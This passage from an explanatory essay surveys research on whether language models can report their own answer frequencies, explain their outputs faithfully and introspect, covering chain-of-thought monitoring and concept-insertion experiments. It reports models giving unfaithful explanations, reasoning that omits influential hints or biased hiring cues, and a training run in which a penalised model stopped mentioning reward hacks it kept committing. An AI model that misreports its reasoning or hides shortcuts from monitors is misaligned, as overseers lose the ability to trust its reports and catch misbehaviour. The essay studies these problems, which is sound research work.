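When these models described the range of their answers, they did worse than if they had given a single answer. A single answer is a strong baseline because these models always gave the same answer on half or more of the questions. The summaries often described variety that wasn't there. In 36% of cases, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possible answers after reasoning about the question, although its sampled answers all agreed. Four models trained specifically to reason had the same difficulty.

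The last column shows that the models could write a good summary when given 20 of their own answers. This takes no self-knowledge, since any competent reader could summarise the same answers.

In one task from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), newer models read a prompt and estimate how often a certain feature would appear if they answered it many times. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a small programming problem would call at least one of a list of built-in Python functions, but only one of its five solutions did. Five is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, the chance of seeing one or fewer would be only about 2 in 10,000. The model had reasoned that `max()` was "the idiomatic and most common choice". That is a reasonable claim about how programmers write such code, but it poorly predicted what this model would write.

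The researchers picked this case to illustrate an error, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. To measure that, they compared 18 models on nine kinds of question about the models' own behaviour. A skill score of 0 means a model did no better than a simple rule that ignores the individual example, and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

That average says less about frequencies than it might seem to. Several of the nine tasks ask for something else, such as predicting the full text of an answer. The comparison also used only one sample per prompt, so the measured "rate" of a feature was always 0 or 1. The scoring rule still rewards accuracy on average. If a feature has a true rate $p$ and the model states $r$, the expected squared error is

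$$(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $r = p$. But many of the samples came from runs at temperature 0, where a model nearly always takes its most probable path, so they don't represent the spread of answers at ordinary settings.

A tenth task comes closest to asking for the computed probabilities. Seven open models were asked to estimate the gap between the probabilities of their top two answers to a multiple-choice question, or name the answer they ranked second. Adding this task lowered the average skill of all seven by between 0.008 and 0.040. With ten tasks weighted equally, drops of that size imply that every model scored below 0 on the new one. The simple rule has an advantage because it uses the model's true average, which the model isn't given. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a model can read off its own probabilities and report them.

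However, there is some evidence that models can predict their own choices. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and averaged each model's probabilities over ten runs with written reasoning. They also asked each model to predict, without reasoning first, which option it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were, so it could anticipate that reasoning would change its answer. Across their tasks, models also predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them, which is relevant to whether such predictions involve introspection.

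However, the researchers collected these predicted probabilities over ten runs; a model didn't write them as percentages for a user. The prompt also spelled out the two options to choose between, whereas a model reporting on an unspecified detail must first notice that the detail is open.

### Counting instead of asking

Models summarise samples better than they predict them, so a developer who wants a percentage in an annotation should have the system run the prompt many times and count the results. The note could then read "Appears to be a man, as in 96 of 100 runs of this prompt", which anyone with access to the generator can check.

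Ten pictures are usually enough to tell a strong default from a nearly even split. If a generator draws men 96% of the time, a set of ten pictures will contain at least nine men in 94% of cases. If it draws men 51% of the time, that happens in only 1.3% of cases. But measuring a rate near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 pictures.

Developers could save money by counting once for common prompts and storing the results, but the audit suggests that stored counts can't safely be reused for similar wordings. On GPT Image 1.5, a system that applied the count for "a person" to a user who had typed "someone" would wrongly describe a man as the usual result.

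## Is a model's answer to "why?" made up afterwards?

Counting how often a generator draws a doctor as a man doesn't show why it did so this time. A user will probably ask, "Why did you make the doctor a man?", and a chatbot will almost always give a fluent answer. The objection is that the chatbot composes this answer after the output exists, and that the answer has no connection with how the output came about.

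An explanation that a model gives after its output can still be accurate, just as a driver can accurately describe an accident afterwards if they saw what happened. The timing matters less than whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the output.

### Sarkar's argument

The objection is set out most fully by Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Suppose a model has produced an output, and the user asks it to explain that output. The argument then runs as follows:

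1. To write the explanation, the model simply runs again, predicting one token after another.
2. A real explanation of the output would draw on facts about how the model computed it, such as the activations, the weights or the training data involved.
3. The second run has no access to those facts.
4. The explanation therefore can't report them. It is only text that has the form of a justification.

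Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. An exoplanation may be correct, but only by chance. In Sarkar's view, asking for an explanation in the same prompt as the answer may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the process that produced the answer.

One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief in 2023 citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and could be found in legal databases. That reply came from the same kind of process as the invented cases, so it wasn't an independent check.

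The argument depends on step 3, which Sarkar states only as a condition: "if this meta-information about the prediction process is not accessible to the model". Whether this condition holds depends on which model is giving the explanation and what it is explaining.

### What a later token can draw on

For a language model explaining its own text, step 3 is too strong. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer doesn't work from the words of the conversation alone. At every layer, it turns each token's activations into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To compute the activations for a new token, it compares a third list, the new token's query, with the keys of all the tokens so far, and takes a weighted average of their values:

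$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $t$ is the new position and $s$ is any position up to and including it. The queries, keys and values are $q$, $k$ and $v$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The better a key matches the query, the more its position contributes to the result, $o_t$. Because the values come from activations, they can carry information that the words don't show.

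The toy model gave "he" a probability of 80%. If the user later asks "Why 'he'?", every token of the reply can draw on the activations from the position where the model computed that probability. This is true even though the reply is a new run. A service may keep the earlier keys and values in memory or compute them again, but the same weights applied to the same text give the same numbers, apart from rounding.

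The model does lack access to some of the facts on Sarkar's list. It uses its weights but can't look them up, and it can't consult its training data. A later token can't attend to the output of the last layer, which is used only to compute the scores, though the layers just below it usually hold similar information. The model also has no access to the random number that picked the token, so if the toy model writes "she", the most it could correctly report is that both words were possible and "she" was the less likely one.

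A model's access to the activations that produced its output also depends on how a developer builds the system. AssumptionMiner, for example, puts the finished program into a new prompt. Even if the same model wrote the program, it now reads the code after different text, so its activations aren't the ones that produced the code. If a service deletes a model's hidden reasoning before the user's next question, the activations from that reasoning are no longer available either.

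Experiments suggest that models use earlier activations in this way, at least when they write. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced how it found a rhyme. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word that line would end with. When the researchers removed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

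A state that had not yet appeared in the text therefore influenced a word several tokens later. Some of the influence may have passed through the words in between, since the model wrote them to lead up to the ending. Using a plan to write a poem is also different from describing the plan to someone who asks. But the experiment rules out the simple version of step 3, in which only the visible words carry over from one token to the next. Experiments can test whether an explanation uses the activations, and some have found reports that do depend on the model's internal states.

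### Pictures drawn by another model

Sarkar's argument holds for most pictures, because the activations that shaped the picture stay in a separate image model. If the user asks about the doctor and the chatbot replies, "I showed a woman to reflect the many women in medicine", it has only the prompt and the finished picture to go on. The reply may fit the picture, but none of it can come from the process that produced the picture.

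The exception is what the language model itself added. If it added "a woman" to the prompt and the rewritten prompt is still in the conversation, "because I added those words" is a good answer that anyone can check. But a chatbot asked why the successful people in Baum and Villasenor's test all looked white, male and young would have had no basis for an answer, since no rewritten prompt mentioned those traits.

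A single network that both writes text and draws pictures token by token would be different, because its reply could attend to activations from the picture's tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its Images 2.0 model works this way.

Sarkar recommends that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say it is "incapable of explaining" its own behaviour, and then give arguments for and against its original answer. This disclaimer would be accurate for a picture drawn by another model, but it is too strong, given the argument, for text the model wrote itself. Sarkar also points out that users often don't need to know how the model produced its output. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mainly wants to know what the formula does, and a model can explain this from the formula alone.

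### Carrying the one

A model can have access to its earlier activations and still not use them. Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 when it doesn't write out any steps. One set of calculations estimates the sum while another, running in parallel, works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate put the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer would have to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

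When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method works, but it isn't the one the model used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such examples. If so, it would give the same explanation whatever method it had used.

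Claude may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer, which carrying the one does. Teachers who ask "How did you get that?" often want a justification. But the same explanation would mislead a user who wants to know how the model works, and its wording doesn't show whether the model is justifying its answer or describing how it produced it.

This example covers one kind of problem in one older model, and Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. It still shows that a model can describe its method incorrectly even when its answer is correct, so the description can't be taken at face value.

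### When the obvious story is true

Sometimes the obvious explanation of a model's answer is correct. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its activations first represent that Dallas is in Texas and then connect this to Austin. When researchers replaced the "Texas" concepts with "California" ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. If Claude explained its answer by writing that Dallas is in Texas, it would name a real cause.

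That wouldn't show that Claude had consulted its activations, because anyone who knows some American geography would give the same explanation. To find out whether explanations depend on the process behind an answer, researchers need cases like the addition problem, where the process differs from the explanation people would expect.

The same consideration may explain some of the mixed results in earlier research. Sarkar cites several studies in which models misdescribed the reasons for their answers, but also one in which they did about as well as LIME, a standard technique, at identifying the parts of the input that mattered most. LIME finds those parts by changing the input and observing how the output changes. If a film review contains the word "terrible", LIME will pick that word, and so will someone guessing sensibly, so a model's agreement with LIME is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

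### Explaining a wrong guess about someone's age

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, came close to testing whether a model that explains its mistakes well is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Lee showed six models three handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked which came from a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The texts don't settle this, so a model has to make assumptions about who wrote each one, much as an image generator has to make assumptions when asked to draw a doctor.

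Lee chose answers that go against stereotype. The teenager's answer is formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's is about ice hockey season tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct labels and asked the model what had led it to its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come from sessions in which the models had no information about the source of the texts. The last column also includes sessions with other instructions.

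| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations with a word such as "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Three of the models did no better than random guessing, which would get a third of the matches right, while Claude Fable 5 was nearly always right. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, yet its explanations were by far the most self-critical. In one, it acknowledged that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. Consistent with this, 108 of DeepSeek's 114 explanations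 opened by thanking the user.

The mismatch between explanation and judgement comes from DeepSeek alone, though. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones generally used words about stereotyping more often, from 2% of explanations for GPT-4o to 19% for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini. The count also doesn't distinguish between relying on a stereotype and trying to avoid one.

The study also doesn't show that DeepSeek's explanations were false. In 38 of 42 sessions, it attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults, as a model that relied on the stereotype would. Its admission that it did so may well be right. But any reader who knew the labels could have worked out the same explanation from the texts, so a correct explanation isn't evidence that DeepSeek had access to the process that produced its answer. Each session also started from scratch, so Lee couldn't test whether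 explaining a mistake improves the next judgement.

One of Lee's variations comes closer to testing the explanations themselves. Telling the models that the answers came from "a community-college biology final" lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. An explanation that attributed a mistake to this phrase would therefore have included a plausible cause that Lee had introduced. However, Lee counted only words related to stereotyping, thanks, and blaming the text or the task, so the results don't show whether any explanation mentioned the phrase as a cause.

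### Reasoning written before the answer

DeepSeek wrote its explanations after its answers. Many models now write a chain of thought first. This is the best case for a stated assumption because the reasoning, like a rewritten prompt, comes early enough to affect the output. If a model writes "I'll make the doctor a woman" before it begins a story, that sentence makes "she" more probable throughout the story.

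People who look for misbehaviour in AI systems already rely on this. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and longer reasoning is usually more revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls the method "a new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

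A model's written reasoning can be faithful on one question and not on another. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64, its activations represented the square root of 64, in line with the steps it wrote. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one in its activations. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number to find steps that would lead there, even though it wrote the steps before the answer.

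### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also test a chain of thought without examining activations. They add a cue that they expect to influence the answer, confirm that it does, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. The cues in the study lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

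Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date, and their developers hadn't trained them to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models with that training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their prompts contained hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The reasoning was some help, but it usually left out a known influence.

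An assumption about a person can work like an unmentioned hint. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real CVs from the information technology sector, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in a simple setting this worked. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

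In some versions of the experiment, the model wrote a brief chain of thought before its decision. Karvonen and Marks report that this reasoning consistently justified the biased results on neutral-sounding grounds. Leaving out the names didn't remove the bias, because models also reacted to a line about belonging to a college's alumni network. The researchers compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory.

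A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, so the best evidence that race mattered came from an intervention. The researchers used a separate set of texts to find which patterns in the model's activations track race and gender, then moved those activations to the midpoint between the groups. This typically reduced the gaps to under one percentage point. The activations therefore contained a cause of the decisions that the written reasoning omitted.

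A recruiter couldn't detect this by reading a single explanation. Suppose a model invites 52 of 100 candidates from one group and 40 of 100 from the other, and each pair of CVs differs only in the name. At least 12 of the 100 pairs must have received different decisions. In many of the other pairs, the decision would have been the same under either name, so a neutral explanation may be accurate. To tell which kind of case this is, the recruiter would have to run the same CV again with another name, preferably several times.

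### When training penalises the words

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning by accident. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

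| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring this model by counting suspicious words would have thought it was behaving much better, even though its solutions showed more signs of hacking than before. Training makes outputs with low rewards less likely. If the model is penalized when its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by no longer using the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, but if it stops using the shortcut, it also loses the points the shortcut earns.

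The penalty probably caused the decline, since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning. The penalty made the model's reasoning less useful, but the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end.

The damage isn't always measurable. OpenAI also graded some models' reasoning by accident, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

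Lists of assumptions could come under the same pressure. Suppose a developer penalised a generator whenever its list included an embarrassing entry such as "I assumed the doctor was white". The generator could avoid the penalty by drawing a wider range of doctors or by leaving out the entry, and leaving it out might be easier to learn. A developer who wanted more varied pictures would do better to reward variety in the pictures and not reward or penalise the list.

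### Reasoning that stays in the activations

A chain of thought can be accurate and still leave out much of the computation behind the answer. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. A model that can do more in its activations needs to write out less of its reasoning.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that this ability to solve problems without written reasoning improves with better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They judged pretraining by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved its ability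 to reason without writing.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, gathers further evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with lower monitorability. This is awkward for developers, since lower perplexity is one of their main goals in pretraining. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before each token. Whatever the cause, OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

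A model can also do some of its reasoning while producing meaningless text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models already do consequential computation during stretches of filler tokens. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute activations, which later tokens can attend to. A reader of the transcript would see only the filler.

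Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model that can shape its reasoning on instruction might be able to keep something out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control as good news, and found that control decreased with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. The November study is less reassuring. It found that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and with training on text written by other models. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

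Neither ability directly measures how much a chain of thought leaves out. OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. An assumption stated in a chain of thought will still be able to affect the output, but it will become less safe to infer that the model made no others.

### Training for informative reasoning

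If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to do the reverse. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the output, which measures how much reading the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will produce:

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

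Here $X$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output, and $H$ is entropy. Suppose a model writes stories about male doctors 70% of the time and female doctors 30% of the time. A reader who hasn't seen the chain has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the doctor's sex. If the chain always states the sex correctly, reading it removes all 0.88 bits.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one whose training had compressed its reasoning and one that had been trained to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether a monitor approves of the reasoning, so it doesn't encourage models to hide things the way Google's penalty did.

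But reasoning can be informative about an output without explaining it. The sentence "The doctor will be a woman" provides the full 0.88 bits but gives no reason for that choice. It may still be all the user needs as a stated assumption, since it comes before the story and can shape it.

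## Can a model report on its own internal state?

A language model that explains its own text can draw on the activations that produced the text, but the addition example shows that it may describe a method it never used. A report therefore counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes. Researchers have tested for this dependence in several ways since 2024, with mixed results.

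### What would count as introspection

A report counts as introspection rather than a good guess only if it changes when the internal state changes and is more accurate than an outside observer could be with the same evidence. Philosophers call that advantage over the observer privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself but other people have to infer.

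In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan use a looser definition that does not involve an outside observer. They count a report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. In one of their examples, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly judges whether its temperature setting is high or low.

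Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they only read a thermometer. Song and colleagues instead require a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

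When the temperature test was repeated with four models from OpenAI and Google, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. The task is hard because temperature is set outside the network, which can only infer it from the sampled words. The failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether models can report states inside the network, such as a representation of a doctor as a woman.

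Any reader can list the assumptions visible in a finished output. Introspection matters for what the output doesn't show, such as how likely the model was to make a doctor male, what decided that choice, or how the model will fill in a detail it hasn't reached yet.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know things about their own behaviour that other models can't learn from examples. They asked models about prompts they had not yet answered, using questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" Asking for a property of the answer kept the model from just answering the prompt.

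Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model to be predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

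Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In a further test, training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed GPT-4o's behaviour. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself, but its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

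Training Llama on its own behaviour made it better at predicting its defaults, in the sense of how often it gives each answer. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter in 70% of runs. On prompts about animals, the training cut Llama's average error on such frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 points, although the training examples contained only its most likely answers. Llama didn't state a percentage itself, so the researchers obtained one by asking it the same question 20 times.

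The method failed where it would have been most useful for annotation. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, the kind of detail that a prompt leaves open. They also failed to predict the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by internally working out its answer and then extracting the property it was asked about, which is feasible for one word but not for a whole story.

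The second model in these comparisons was also quite unlike the first. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter observer. Their 21 open models included pairs that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. For two possible next words after a text $C$, they calculated each model's preference from its probabilities:

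$$\Delta = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C)$$

In the toy case where "he" has probability 0.80 and "she" 0.20, the difference in log probability is log 4, about 1.39. The model was then asked in words which continuation was better. If models introspect, a model's stated preference should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but this didn't happen. Similar models predicted each other well, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. In a parallel test on grammar, the correlation between stated and computed preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

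Choosing between two next words is very close to choosing between "he" and "she", so this result counts against trusting an untrained model's account of its defaults. But asking a model which continuation is "better" isn't quite the same as asking what it would write. A model could rate "she" as equally good and still write "he" four times in five. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues found necessary.

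### Reporting how much each factor counted

Predicting an answer doesn't explain it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked whether models can report the factors behind a choice. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height and floor space, and preferred the option with the higher total:

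$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the character's weight for that attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense about flats. The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the learned ones.

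| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The further training used half the characters and the test used the other half, so the models hadn't memorised the answers. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the training also improved reports about preferences the models had before the experiment.

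Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a report on a standing tendency, such as writing doctors as men. It doesn't show that the model inspects anything while it chooses. Training on the choices may have taught the model a description of Macbeth's preferences as well as the preferences themselves, and Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. An outsider could also estimate the weights statistically from the same 50 choices, so the case for privileged access is weak. As with the ethical dilemmas Naphade and colleagues used, the prompt stated the choice, so the models didn't have to notice that a detail was unspecified.

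### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, controlled the internal state directly. The experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, worked as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
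2. Tell the model that researchers can insert "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the pattern at one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an inserted thought before it writes the word, and names the right concept.

The order in step 4 matters. If researchers strengthen "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become more probable. To answer "yes" before naming anything, the model must already have some internal sign that its state has changed.

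Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the inserted concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing inserted, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Inserting concepts also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. A correct report is therefore good evidence that a concept was inserted, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing was. If researchers inserted a concept in half of all trials, there would still be a 44% chance that a trial without a correct report contained an inserted concept. In one failed trial where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

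The model also needed the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even in successful trials, the experiment can confirm only that the model detected a thought and identified the concept. The model may have invented its descriptions of how the thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model about its own output. The researchers inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply, where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident. When they also inserted the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer thus depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text, but it was wrong, because the researchers had written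 the word. A report can depend on an internal state and still misidentify the cause of an output.

### Replications with open models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats the insertion test with 821 concepts on two large open models. It scores detection separately from naming the concept, as does *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The table gives the rates for each measure at its best layer, excluding incoherent replies.

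| Model | Reported an insertion | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected that something had happened but could not identify what. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then make up its content.

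The trials with zero false alarms had no insertion, so they could not show whether an insertion makes the model readier to agree to strange claims. At one setting with an insertion, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and answered "yes" in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An insertion clearly does make the model readier to agree, but these rates were lower than for the real question, so this effect does not explain all of the detections.

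Detection also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a model that by default almost always denied that a concept had been inserted, though its middle layers carried a clear signal of the insertion. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also identify the concepts to some extent. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that inserting a concept makes the model more likely to output its name, so the model could name the concept without recognising it.

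Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether a model that reports an inserted thought has detected the insertion or only that its state is unusual. To test this, they added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported inserted thoughts in these trials too. When the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

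This confusion would matter for a list of assumptions, which has to distinguish between assumptions that came from the user's words and those the model supplied. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, so those experiments hadn't shown privileged access.

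They also require that a model represent its own state as a state before it counts as introspecting in a strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold would be accurate without meeting this condition. The condition matters for the question of whether a model is self-aware, but an annotation could do without it, because a simple mechanism that reliably reports the right assumption serves the user well.

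Newer designs try to exclude these alternatives. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has models report where in the text an insertion occurred, so that each answer is clearly right or wrong. It finds evidence that reporting also depends on a separate internal "gate", because supplying the position to the network wasn't enough to restore the report when the gate was off. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares each report with a sham insertion, a random disturbance of equal impact and an observer who sees only the text. It also includes a model that other researchers had trained to notice insertions, to check that the test can detect this ability when it exists. That model scored 5.15 on a standard measure of detection, equivalent to 99.5% hits with 0.5% false alarms. Models can evidently learn to detect insertions very well, but this result doesn't show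 how well they do without such training.

Insertion experiments provide limited evidence about whether models can report their assumptions. A mechanism that responds to anomalies could detect an inserted thought about bread, but it would miss a default assumption, such as that a doctor is male, because defaults aren't anomalous.

### Training models to explain their own computations

If untrained models are poor at this, developers could train them on correct explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did so with three kinds of question, using established analysis methods to supply the answers:

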